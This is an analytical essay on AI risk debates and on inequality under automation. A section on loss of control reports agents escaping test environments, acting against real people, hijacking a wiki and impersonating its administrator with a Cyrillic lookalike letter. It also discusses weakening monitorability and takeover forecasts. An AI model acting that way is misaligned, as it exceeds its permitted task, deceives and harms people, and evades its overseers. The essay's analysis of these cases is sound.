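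A financial interest is a good reason to discount a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. It also poorly explains some of the warnings about extinction. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers, and the proposed six-month pause would have cost the leading laboratories money. Some executives took the other side, so working for an AI company didn't predict someone's position. Nick Clegg of Meta warned that year against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, called it absurd to spend all our time debating extinction.

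The argument is stronger when it concerns effects, because academics with no stake in a company can still help it by repeating how powerful its product is. The sensible response is to examine who would gain from each proposed rule, which doesn't require settling whether extinction is likely.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan later developed a much fuller sceptical case with Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, and they reject treating AI as something like a separate species. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compares AI's likely effect to that of the industrial revolution and says that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics.

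Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI changes the economy gradually, which gives people time to adapt. After a company develops a new capability, somebody has to build a product around it, organisations have to change how they work, and lawyers and regulators have to approve the result. Many readers accept this but still reject the essay's views on safety, as the two acknowledged in their newsletter in May 2026. A criminal who wants to use AI for a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change its workflows.

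They therefore make a separate argument about misuse. They prefer resilience, meaning many defences spread across society, to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. With AI, they expect rivals to match the leading systems within months, and the core techniques are well known.

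The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that controlling AI does require technical breakthroughs, and that a gradual impact doesn't make a technology normal. The objection seems right about takeover. A company could introduce AI into its operations over twenty years and still end up with systems that nobody can correct.

In July 2026 Narayanan stated the theory's limits more openly, telling a machine-learning conference that it holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it". In August he and Kapoor reported, on early evidence from two case studies, that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. METR's estimate points the other way. According to Salvaggio, METR found that Anthropic's models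 improved in a year by as much as had previously taken two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Both findings could be correct, since agents might greatly speed up well-defined tasks without being able to choose good research questions. But the "normal technology" case now depends on AI's ability to improve AI, which evaluators are measuring month by month.

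Commentators have criticized the compromise from both sides. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects the word "normal" as a critic of AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that it would be wrong to dismiss people who expect superintelligence within a few years. He separates their view of where AI is heading from their view of how fast and how far it will go, which is useful because Narayanan disagrees with them mostly about speed.

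### Whether loss of control is still hypothetical

In the summer of 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access for a test of their hacking skills. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents in the industry. The institute paused its riskiest tests until it had restricted internet access and begun to monitor the agents in real time.

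In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counts three major cases in which agents got out of their test environments. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. They imitated an administrator's account by replacing one letter of the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because he thinks it encourages people to imagine a rebellious person and obscures other problems. One is that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for many months before telling anyone.

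These incidents were far from a takeover. The agents harmed few people, and their operators could switch them off. But they show AI systems taking consequential actions, outside a simulation, that nobody intended. In 2023, critics could fairly call such actions imaginary. Detecting this behaviour is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute, tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. Monitors usually review the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Many of those properties are weakening in the newest models, some faster than the researchers had expected.

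An AI takeover is still a forecast, but a growing number of well-informed people think it could happen soon. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that anyone who tried to stop the AI systems would then be as helpless as a person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

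In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. If the two figures cover the same twelve months, they imply roughly a 30% chance that such a system, once built, would take over before the year ended.

These are one expert's judgements, and they're open to the same complaint as the 5% from the survey. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano's main reason, which is that recent events look like what one would expect "shortly before something really bad would happen". Other people can see the same events as software faults that better security will fix. Still, his forecast changes the argument about urgency, because Lazar and colleagues assumed that most people who feared extinction thought it distant, and said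 that anyone who thought it near should call for a halt. Christiano thinks it is near, and wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms right now. The suspicion about motives doesn't fit him easily either, since he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September and said publicly that the company wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

### Attempts to reconcile the two camps

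*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* is the most careful attempt from 2023 to reconcile the two sides. It describes two stereotypes, Ethics and Alignment. The Ethics person cares about bias, workers and corporate power, sees the problems as social and thinks AI is overhyped. The Alignment person cares about extinction, sees the problems as technical and believes the hype. Many people fit neither stereotype, because someone can fear uncontrollable AI and also think that companies exploit that fear.

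Even the usual labels cause offence. "Near-term" suggests that people who work on discrimination are short-sighted, although discrimination will last a long time. Reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk implies that it isn't a safety failure when a biased system wrongly rejects someone.

Stereotypes aside, the two sides have one large disagreement, about how likely it is that humans will be unable to control AI agents. It affects their views on much else, including how to divide money and which laws are proportionate. It also affects how far they trust each other's motives, since people who think the danger is negligible will wonder why others keep talking about it. The remedies offered in 2023 were mostly meetings, such as informal sessions at academic conferences and a workshop at Stanford. Some on the Ethics side also wanted an admission that talk of extinction benefits technology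 companies, whether or not the danger is real.

Conversation alone probably won't settle a dispute about how likely an AI takeover is, but the incidents of 2026 may help, because both camps have reasons to care about them. A law requiring OpenAI to report promptly when its agents take over someone's website would provide some of the transparency that Gebru and colleagues asked for in 2023, as well as some of the evidence needed by people who fear an AI takeover. A foundation with one grant to give would still have to choose between the camps, and its choice would depend largely on how likely it thought a takeover was.

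## The argument that inequality is the underlying problem

Several writers think AI's present harms and a possible AI takeover have the same cause. In their view, AI is dangerous mainly because a few rich companies own it and profit from using it at other people's expense, so the unequal distribution of wealth and power matters more than the technology. If they are right, a foundation would not have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing a takeover.

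### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries, redesigns itself to do it better, and ends up destroying civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang compared this machine to a technology start-up, which also tries to grow exponentially and wipe out its competitors. The machine lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition, so it doesn't evaluate whether more strawberries are a good idea. In Chiang's view, corporations lack insight too. The people who run them could question their company's goals, but the market doesn't reward them for it. Chiang was therefore less afraid of superintelligence than of the power that Google, Facebook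 and Amazon already had.

In a 2021 interview with Ezra Klein, part of which appears in downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*, Chiang said that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought people would fear new technology much less if every country worked like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. When a machine can do someone's job, the employer decides whether to sack them to cut costs, and losing the job does less harm where the state supports people without work.

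*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) is more concerned with who makes the decisions. Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the non-profit board that controlled the company tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned within days, and most of the board left. O'Sullivan concludes that the aim was never to save humanity, only to make a profit. That goes too far, since some employees may have acted out of loyalty, and the board had complained about honesty rather than a dangerous product. But the board existed to restrain the company, and it failed to do so as soon as investors and staff opposed it.

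Joel Kotkin makes a more general argument about oligarchy in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026). He writes that the leading technology companies have more power than any state except China, and that AI will let their owners consolidate that power. As part of his evidence, he says that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each "worth more" than Italy or Canada. This seems to compare a company's market value with a country's annual output, which are different kinds of quantity. The comparison also leaves out powers that states have and companies lack, such as taxing and imprisoning people.

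Richard Murphy, an emeritus professor of accounting, argues in *Wealth Is Not the Biggest Problem We Face* (Naked Capitalism, 2026) that the real problem is the abuse of power. He thinks wealth can be benign, and that it generally was in the hands of the Quaker families who owned Cadbury and Rowntree.

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A small number of companies and investors decide which AI systems to build and what to use them for.
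2. Competition rewards them for profit and growth, even when other people bear the costs.
3. Most of the harm that people fear from AI results from those rewards, and would be much smaller under different owners with different incentives.
4. So AI is dangerous mainly because of who owns it and what the market rewards them for.
5. So reducing inequality of wealth and power should come before work on AI itself.

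Chiang stops at the fourth step, asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism rather than abandon it. O'Sullivan comes closer to the fifth, because he thinks neglecting present institutions is a larger risk than imagined future minds.

### How much depends on ownership

The first premise leaves out governments. Klein (2023), in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, found Chiang's point persuasive but added that the ends to which governments could turn AI "make the blood run cold". A secret police force, for example, does not operate for profit. Public and private power may also be hard to separate, since AI infrastructure now depends on both concentrated private ownership and state procurement, as Burrows (2026) points out. This favours Murphy's version of the argument, because nationalising an AI company only moves power from shareholders to ministers.

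The third premise is convincing for unemployment and workplace surveillance. O'Sullivan describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices set workers' routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. A worker-owned firm could buy the same devices and use them differently.

The premise is much weaker for an AI takeover. Chiang argues that a machine with human-level understanding would have insight, and would see that covering the planet with strawberries serves nobody. But an AI could understand that people don't want this and do it anyway, if training had given it that aim. Philosophers call this independence of intelligence and moral values the orthogonality thesis. Chiang's own account of corporations seems to support it, because executives have insight and still do harm when the market rewards them for something else, and developers also use rewards to train AI systems.

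Chiang suggests that billionaires imagine a ruthless AI because they are ruthless themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't make the danger unreal, and neither do the financial motives that critics suspected in 2023. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports that he has also argued that an "intelligence explosion" through recursive self-improvement becomes less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. That position was reasonable in 2021, but METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic makes it harder to rely on.

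### Kemp's history of collapse

The strongest historical case for treating inequality as the underlying problem is *Goliath's Curse* (2025), by Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He argues that over the past 5,000 years, inequality and domination have weakened states until some shock brought them down.

Kemp calls a society built on domination a Goliath. Three conditions allow one to form: resources such as grain that rulers can see, steal and store; weapons that one group can monopolise; and "caged land" that people can't easily leave. *The people’s history of collapse*, a summary of the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a fishing village where one family finds a good fishing spot and learns to smoke its catch. The family can then help its neighbours in bad times, so they owe it favours, and it arms a few people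 to protect its stores. Anyone who objects has no weapons and nowhere to go. In larger societies, elites then compete for status and extract more from everyone else, which leads to corruption, infighting and poor health. The weakened society collapses when it faces a drought, plague or invasion that a healthier one would have survived.

In this argument, AI is a product of the same kind of hierarchy. Kemp told Carrington (2025), in *Give Us Equality or Give Us Death?*, that AI, nuclear weapons and climate change come from "a very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups". He also fears a "Silicon Goliath", a future in which algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom.

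His evidence is of three kinds. The first is a catalogue of how long about 300 states lasted (Wismayer, *Humanity's Endgame*). The average was 326 years, but only 155 for the largest states (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, *Goliath's Curse*). *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues, 2023) analysed premodern states as demographers analyse human ageing, and found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off.

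The second kind of evidence is archaeological. When people settled Çatalhöyük, in what is now Turkey, about 9,000 years ago, their houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same food. After roughly a thousand years, house sizes began to diverge. Economists estimate that the settlement's Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), doubled within three centuries. A few centuries later, the inhabitants had gone. Kemp finds similar sequences in Mali, Mexico and the Andes, using house sizes, burial goods and monuments as signs of inequality.

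The third kind comes from skeletons. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and people around the Mediterranean grew taller again after it fell.

The skeletons suggest that Roman rule was bad for ordinary people's health, but not that inequality brought Rome down. The ageing study is the most systematic part of the evidence, but it doesn't identify the cause of ageing. Timothy Kohler, one of its authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. Growing inequality could be one of those dynamics, but so could exhausted soil or mounting debt.

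The claim about inequality therefore rests mainly on the case studies, which make it hard to tell whether inequality caused the collapses. Kemp writes that growing inequality of wealth "may be close to an iron law throughout history", a line quoted in Resilience's review of *Goliath’s Curse* (2026). If inequality rises in almost every society, it will rise before almost every collapse, whether or not it is the cause, and before most golden ages too. To separate cause from coincidence, one would have to compare societies where inequality rose quickly with similar ones where it rose slowly, and see which ended sooner. Kemp has some evidence of this kind. *The people's history of collapse* reports that more egalitarian early settlements tended to last longer, and that how long Chinese emperors lasted correlated with how much the state extracted. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns settlements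 and individual emperors rather than whole states.

Reviewers have raised related doubts. Stephen Riggins, a sociologist, writes in Peace Magazine's review of *Goliath's Curse* (2026) that Kemp "surely" exaggerates the negative influence of inequality and says little about what made life meaningful in places such as Cahokia, in Illinois. Andrew Lynch, in The Irish Times' review of *Goliath's Curse* (2025), finds the book powerful but occasionally too sure of itself. A critic excerpted in Book Marks' *Goliath's Curse* notes Kemp's concession that the first section contains much educated guesswork. Ikenberry (2026), in *Goliath's Curse*, lists inequality as one of several causes, alongside territorial overreach, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership. Kemp would answer that inequality produces the others, which is possible but harder to establish than that all of them contribute.

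Kemp believes that past collapses often made ordinary people better off by freeing them from taxes and forced labour. If so, the collapses that inequality caused were not always great harms, and the case for putting inequality first depends on a modern collapse being worse. Kemp gives three reasons to expect this: elites now fight with nuclear weapons, most people can no longer go back to farming, and the shocks themselves are more severe. All three are plausible, but the more the modern world differs from Rome, the less we can learn about it from Rome. Kemp's estimate of a 20% to 50% chance of global collapse before 2100, which Riggins reports, therefore seems to depend less on the 5,000 years of history than on his view of modern weapons, climate and technology.

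### The HANDY model

A mathematical model gives one precise account of how inequality could destroy a society. Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published it in *Ecological Economics* in 2014 and called it HANDY, for "human and nature dynamics". It follows four quantities over time: the number of commoners, the number of elites, the stock of natural resources and the stock of accumulated wealth. They change by these rules:

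1. Nature regrows by itself, and commoners deplete it by working. The amount they extract is a depletion rate multiplied by the number of commoners and by the nature that remains.
2. Everything they extract becomes wealth. Elites produce nothing.
3. Both groups live off the wealth. A commoner's full ration is bare subsistence, and an elite's ration is larger by a fixed multiple. When wealth falls below a safe reserve, all rations shrink in proportion.
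4. In most runs, each group has births equal to 3% of its number a year. Deaths are 1% a year for people who have at least subsistence, and rise steadily to 7% as their consumption falls to zero.

Suppose an elite's ration is 100 times a commoner's. When shortages cut all rations by a third, commoners' death rate rises to 3% a year and their numbers stop growing. Elites still have about 67 times subsistence, so their numbers keep growing by 2% a year and they consume more and more of what remains. Elites begin to go hungry only when the commoners, who produce everything, are down to a hundredth of subsistence and dying of famine.

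Without elites, the simulated society reached a stable balance if its depletion rate was low enough. At two and a half times the best rate, it oscillated before settling. At four times, it went through repeated booms and busts, and at five and a half times it collapsed for good. So an equal society can also destroy itself. Societies with both workers and non-workers could reach a balance too if everyone got the same ration. But when elites got 100 times the commoners' ration, society collapsed even at the depletion rate that had been best without them. The elites began as one person for every 100,000 commoners, and nothing seemed wrong for centuries. After the collapse, nature recovered because hardly anyone was left to use it.

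Critics complain, correctly, that this outcome is built into the assumptions. If both groups have births of 3%, each can hold steady only when its members get exactly two thirds of subsistence. Both groups can't meet that condition if one always gets more than the other, so any permanent difference in rations rules out a lasting balance, no matter how small the difference is or how much nature provides. Motesharrei and co-authors did find stable societies with elites on ten times the ration, but only by raising the commoners' birth rate to 6.5% and lowering the elites' to 2%. At that balance, commoners live on a twelfth of subsistence.

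The model also leaves out nearly everything a real society might do about the problem. Commoners can't rebel, elites can't lose their fortunes and technology doesn't improve. Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist known for his work on collapse, dismissed the paper when it attracted press attention. HANDY was intended as a tool for thought experiments rather than a description of particular cases, and it is useful in that role. It shows how privilege can shield a ruling group from the early signs of trouble, a mechanism Kemp also describes. The model contains no evidence about whether this happened in Rome or is happening now.

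### How unequal the world is now

The *World Inequality Report 2026*, by Lucas Chancel, Thomas Piketty and colleagues, estimates that the top tenth of earners worldwide receive 53% of all income before tax, and the bottom half 8%. Wealth is much more concentrated, with the richest tenth owning 75% of it and the poorest half 2%.

Global income inequality has fallen since about 2000, largely because incomes in China, and later India, grew faster than incomes in rich countries, but wealth has become more concentrated at the very top. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 adults, held almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and now hold more than 6%, about three times as much as the poorest half of humanity. An expert committee for the G20 group of large economies, led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, reported in November 2025 that the richest 1% had received 41% of all new wealth since 2000,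 while the poorer half of the world had received 1%.

The evidence on inequality within countries is less settled. Stiglitz's committee classed 83% of countries, with about 90% of the world's population, as highly unequal, meaning their income Gini coefficient is above 0.4. The World Bank counts far fewer countries above the same threshold. Its household surveys in poorer countries mostly measure consumption, which varies less than income, and surveys tend to miss the very rich. The committee also found that highly unequal countries were seven times as likely as more equal ones to suffer democratic decline. This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction, since rulers who escape democratic control often enrich their friends.

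These trends pose a problem for Kemp's argument. He describes today's world as one interconnected Goliath, so the natural measure of its health would be global inequality, and global income inequality has fallen for a quarter of a century. This is less of a problem for Chiang and O'Sullivan, who worry about the people who control a few giant companies. A pay rise for a factory worker in Chongqing doesn't reduce Elon Musk's power. The relevant trend for their argument is the concentration of wealth at the very top, which is increasing. Economists disagree about whether AI will speed this up.

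### From root cause to priority

Even if the first four steps of the argument are right, and unequal ownership is the main reason AI is dangerous, the fifth step doesn't follow automatically. Smoking may have caused a patient's lung cancer, but helping the patient to stop smoking wouldn't remove the tumour. It makes sense to deal with the cause first if that works soon enough and the danger would then go away.

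Kemp has given conflicting impressions of how hard it would be to reverse inequality. In the book he calls reversing wealth inequality "surprisingly easy", mainly through taxation. Yet he told Carrington that inequality and elites' capture of politics are part of a 5,000-year process that will be "incredibly difficult to reverse". Both could be true, because a wealth tax is easy to design but hard to pass when the people who would pay it oppose it. Ted Trainer, who reviewed the book for Resilience, calls its proposals naive for this reason. Kemp also proposes capping personal wealth at $10 million. If only one country did this, its richest residents would probably leave, so many governments would have to act together.

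Paul Christiano, by contrast, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If he is even roughly right, a reform that takes a generation will come too late to prevent it, whatever other good it does. Starting with the distribution of power looks much more reasonable if the danger is fifty years away.

The danger would probably also remain. An AI that has learned the wrong aims is dangerous whoever owns it, just as the Chernobyl reactor's design was unsafe even though the Soviet state owned it and no one ran it for private profit. If the Danish state built a very capable system, with no shareholders and every intention of sharing the benefits, its engineers might still be unable to tell whether the system had adopted the aims they intended or only learned to score well in training. Denmark would then have the same problem as OpenAI. It might have more time to look for a solution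 because no investor would be demanding a release, and that could matter a great deal, but only if someone used the time for the technical work.

Chernobyl also illustrates the best reply to this objection. Soviet officials knew of a dangerous flaw in the reactor before the accident and hid it from its operators, and nobody outside the hierarchy had the power to make them disclose it. Knowing the remedy doesn't help if those in charge can refuse to apply it. Even if the fault in an AI system is technical, the distribution of power may determine whether a company delays a release or a government requires a test. OpenAI's board, for example, had the formal authority to restrain the company's chief executive but couldn't use it.

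Invented figures can illustrate how the two problems combine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers find a reliable way to give AI the right aims, and a 40% chance that companies would adopt it if it slowed them down. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 20%. Raising the chance of research success by ten percentage points increases that to 24%, while raising the chance of adoption by ten points increases it to 25%. Neither clearly deserves priority on these numbers, so the choice depends on which improvement is easier to make. If either chance were zero, the chance of both would stay at zero however much the other improved.

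So the reply succeeds against anyone who thinks technical research alone will be enough. It gives less support to putting inequality first, because the power that matters here is control over AI laboratories. Making Denmark more equal would give Danes no say over a laboratory in California, and that laboratory could still be unaccountable if California's incomes were more equal. O'Sullivan's own proposals include requiring developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Both would check the power of AI companies without first changing the distribution of wealth, and many people who fear an AI takeover also support them.

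## Whether AI could make inequality permanent

People often rank inequality below extinction because, unlike extinction, it can be reversed. Whether AI changes this depends on why societies became more equal in the past. If the rich made concessions mainly because they needed other people's work, they may stop once machines can do that work.

### What has reduced inequality before

The economist Thomas Piketty finds that the world has become more equal since the late eighteenth century, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Thomas Piketty on Creating a More Equal Society* (2022). He gives much of the credit to conflict. In *About Capital, Socialism and Ideology*, he traces the beginning of the end of Atlantic slavery to the 1791 slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rather than to enlightened debate in Paris. Institute for Law & AI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives more credit to institutions.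 It argues that Marx was right that industrialisation was pushing wages down and concentrating power, but didn't foresee that liberal institutions would steer industrial countries away from the worst outcomes.

The two explanations can both be true if institutions responded to threats. Carvalho (2025) writes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that advanced economies built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolution.

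Some of the forces that have reduced inequality work only while employers need workers. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, English labourers could demand higher wages because landowners were short of workers. A union's threat to strike works because the employer would lose output. Neither a labour shortage nor a strike would help people if machines could do their work for less than the cost of their food.

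Only some of war's effect on inequality depends on governments needing people. The two world wars destroyed a great deal of property, which reduces fortunes whether or not anyone needs workers. Governments also needed millions of soldiers and factory workers, which gave ordinary people a claim on the state afterwards, but an army of robots wouldn't create that claim.

Taxes and votes don't directly depend on work. A government can tax a robot factory as easily as a textile mill, and an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. So if AI replaced human labour, democratic taxation would be the main peaceful remedy left for inequality, and inequality would be reversible only if that remedy survived.

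### Why Piketty might be right about the future

Philip Trammell is an economist at Epoch, a research organisation that studies AI, and Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster. Their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that AI could remove the economic limits on inequality. They start from Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, wealth becomes ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns than everyone else.

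Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital, which means everything productive besides labour, has needed workers to operate it, and a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. So when the rich accumulated more capital, each unit earned less, while workers became more valuable and wages rose. They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs a new well gets richer, but if all the owners keep digging until water is plentiful, its price collapses and their combined income falls.

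Full automation would stop this correction. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world where capital is abundant and machines can make every good or a close substitute for it. Adding robots would then no longer require adding workers, and almost all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

Those owners are few. The Gini coefficient for US income is 0.42, but for wealth it is 0.75, and for publicly traded shares it is probably well above 0.9. Homes make up about half the wealth of poorer Americans, and owning one would do little to help them profit from automation. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Income inequality could then keep rising, because the rich also have better access to investments in private companies, which hold 19% of US corporate capital, up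 from 8% in 2000.

Other equalising forces would weaken too. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing machines that make their workers more productive, and this advantage disappears if the machines don't need workers. Young people could no longer build up savings from wages, and AI systems that started businesses would belong to people who already owned capital. Heirs have often squandered family fortunes. They could still do so, but they could never earn the money back, and trusts could prevent them from spending it at all.

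### How easily machines replace workers

Economists describe the disagreement about hammers and hands with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets capital's weight in production. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace one input with the other. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2.

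If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, income divides as follows:

capital's income ÷ labour's income = (a ÷ (1 − a)) × (K ÷ L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and labour with 60%, a ratio of two thirds, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises by a factor of 10 to about 6.7 and capital's share rises to 87%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls by a factor of 100 and capital's share falls below 1%. With an elasticity of 1, the exponent is 0, so the shares don't change.

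| Elasticity | Capital's share afterwards | Wages, compared with the start | Total income from capital, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.7 times | down 97% |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 87% | 4.6 times | 46 times |

Wages rise in every row, even where labour's share collapses. With an elasticity of 2, workers become nearly five times richer, but the owners of capital gain far more. This result assumes that only the amount of capital changes. AI that also reduced the weight on labour in the formula could make wages fall.

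Historical evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States. These estimates come from economies where every machine still needed people at some stage, so they are good evidence against Piketty's account of the past but weak evidence about robots that can build and run other robots.

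### Limits on capital's share

The economist Brian Albrecht replied within two weeks in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share, but points out that a rising share need not approach 100%. It would do so only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing without limit. Unlimited growth requires that one more machine always earns enough to cover its yearly loss of value and reward savers for waiting.

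The example above shows how demanding this is. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and capital at first earns 15% a year before wear and tear. If savers lose 6% a year to wear and tear and want another 3% for postponing spending, they stop adding capital when its return falls to 9%. By then capital per worker has risen ninefold, not a hundredfold, and capital's share of income is two thirds.

Rapid progress in AI also makes existing machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, owners who want a 3% return for waiting need to earn 33%. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in an automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, so they think returns could remain high enough to cover this. Whether they are right depends on how productive robots become compared with how quickly they go out of date, and nobody can measure that yet.

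Albrecht's argument weakens the prediction that capital's share will reach 100% more than it weakens the worry about inequality. He accepts that capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%. If a few families owned most of that capital, the result would still be extremely unequal.

### Whether people will still pay for people

Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, offers a different reason why labour's share of income might hold up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.) In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts that people will spend more on goods and services whose value depends on the human who provides them, just as they spent more on what factories and offices produced when workers left farms. He calls these goods and services the relational sector. It includes doctors who deliver a diagnosis in person even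 after AI has done the rest of their work.

In June 2026, Imas told Patel about an experiment in which people offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. When the experimenters said there were 500 copies, offers for the human-made print fell a lot, while offers for the AI print didn't change. People seemed to value a connection with the artist, which is hard to mass-produce.

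In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows how this preference could preserve demand for human work even under unlimited automation. He imagines someone whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K and L are now the machine-made and human-made goods the person consumes. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most one. Yet if K keeps growing while L stays fixed, another machine-made good eventually adds almost no satisfaction, so nearly all spending goes to human-made goods.

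Trammell doesn't expect this to happen. Land and fine beaches will stay scarce too, and countries may spend without limit on armies to outdo one another. Human services also take time. A passenger who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver, even for free. And machines will supply goods that don't exist yet. Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist in 1400 predicting that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yoghurt and would spend everything else on singers. People found other things to buy, and singers' share of spending remained negligible. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation still amount to less than 0.6% of GDP.

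A high labour share also might not help most workers, since a few star performers could receive most of it. Imas offers the relational sector as a scenario, not a forecast, because economists lack data on how much people would pay to keep a human involved. The possibility is a good reason to doubt predictions that labour's share will reach zero, but it does not justify relying on wages to keep incomes roughly equal.

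### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel call a progressive global tax on capital "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht objects that some people would respond to the tax by saving less. With less capital available, firms would have to offer higher returns before tax, and wages would fall. The easier it is to replace workers, the more investment would shrink. An international agreement would stop capital from moving to another country, but people could still save less.

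The blogger Zvi notes in *Dos Capital* that Albrecht seems to care about how well off workers are, while Trammell and Patel care about inequality. Even if workers' welfare is what matters, a government can give them the tax revenue, and in a very rich economy a small tax could support everybody. This argument seems right if most income already goes to capital, but it is less convincing during the transition, when most people still live on wages and a badly designed tax could cost them more than they got back.

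Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth. They also accept that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would not discourage saving, but ownership would still become concentrated. The hardest part is getting countries to agree. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade at an interest rate of 5%, or within a year at 100%. A country that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow all the others and ignore their sanctions.

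Brookings' *Future tax policy* describes a possible second stage of automation in which AI systems run companies and reinvest most of the surplus. The current tax system would then collect little revenue, because the companies would report little profit and people would earn and consume little of what the companies produced.

Zvi doesn't think wealth inequality is a problem in itself. If everyone could live securely on the equivalent of millions of dollars a year, it might not matter much that other people owned galaxies. Such inequality would rank as very long-lasting but low in harm to each person on the criteria used for comparing threats. But Zvi agrees that people have reason to fear great wealth because it becomes power, and those with no power can't be sure that their income will continue.

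### What labour's share shows so far

Capital's share of income in developed countries has historically ranged from 20% to 40%, with the rest going to labour, according to Trammell and Patel. In the US nonfarm business sector, capital's share has recently reached 44%, although its share in the whole economy is lower and has risen less.

Economists disagree about whether labour's share of income has declined. Imas told Patel that statisticians have changed their methods over the past 30 or 40 years, and cited a paper that keeps the methods constant and finds no decline. The choice of method can affect the estimate a great deal. For example, statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed plumber's income is a wage and how much is a return on the van and tools.

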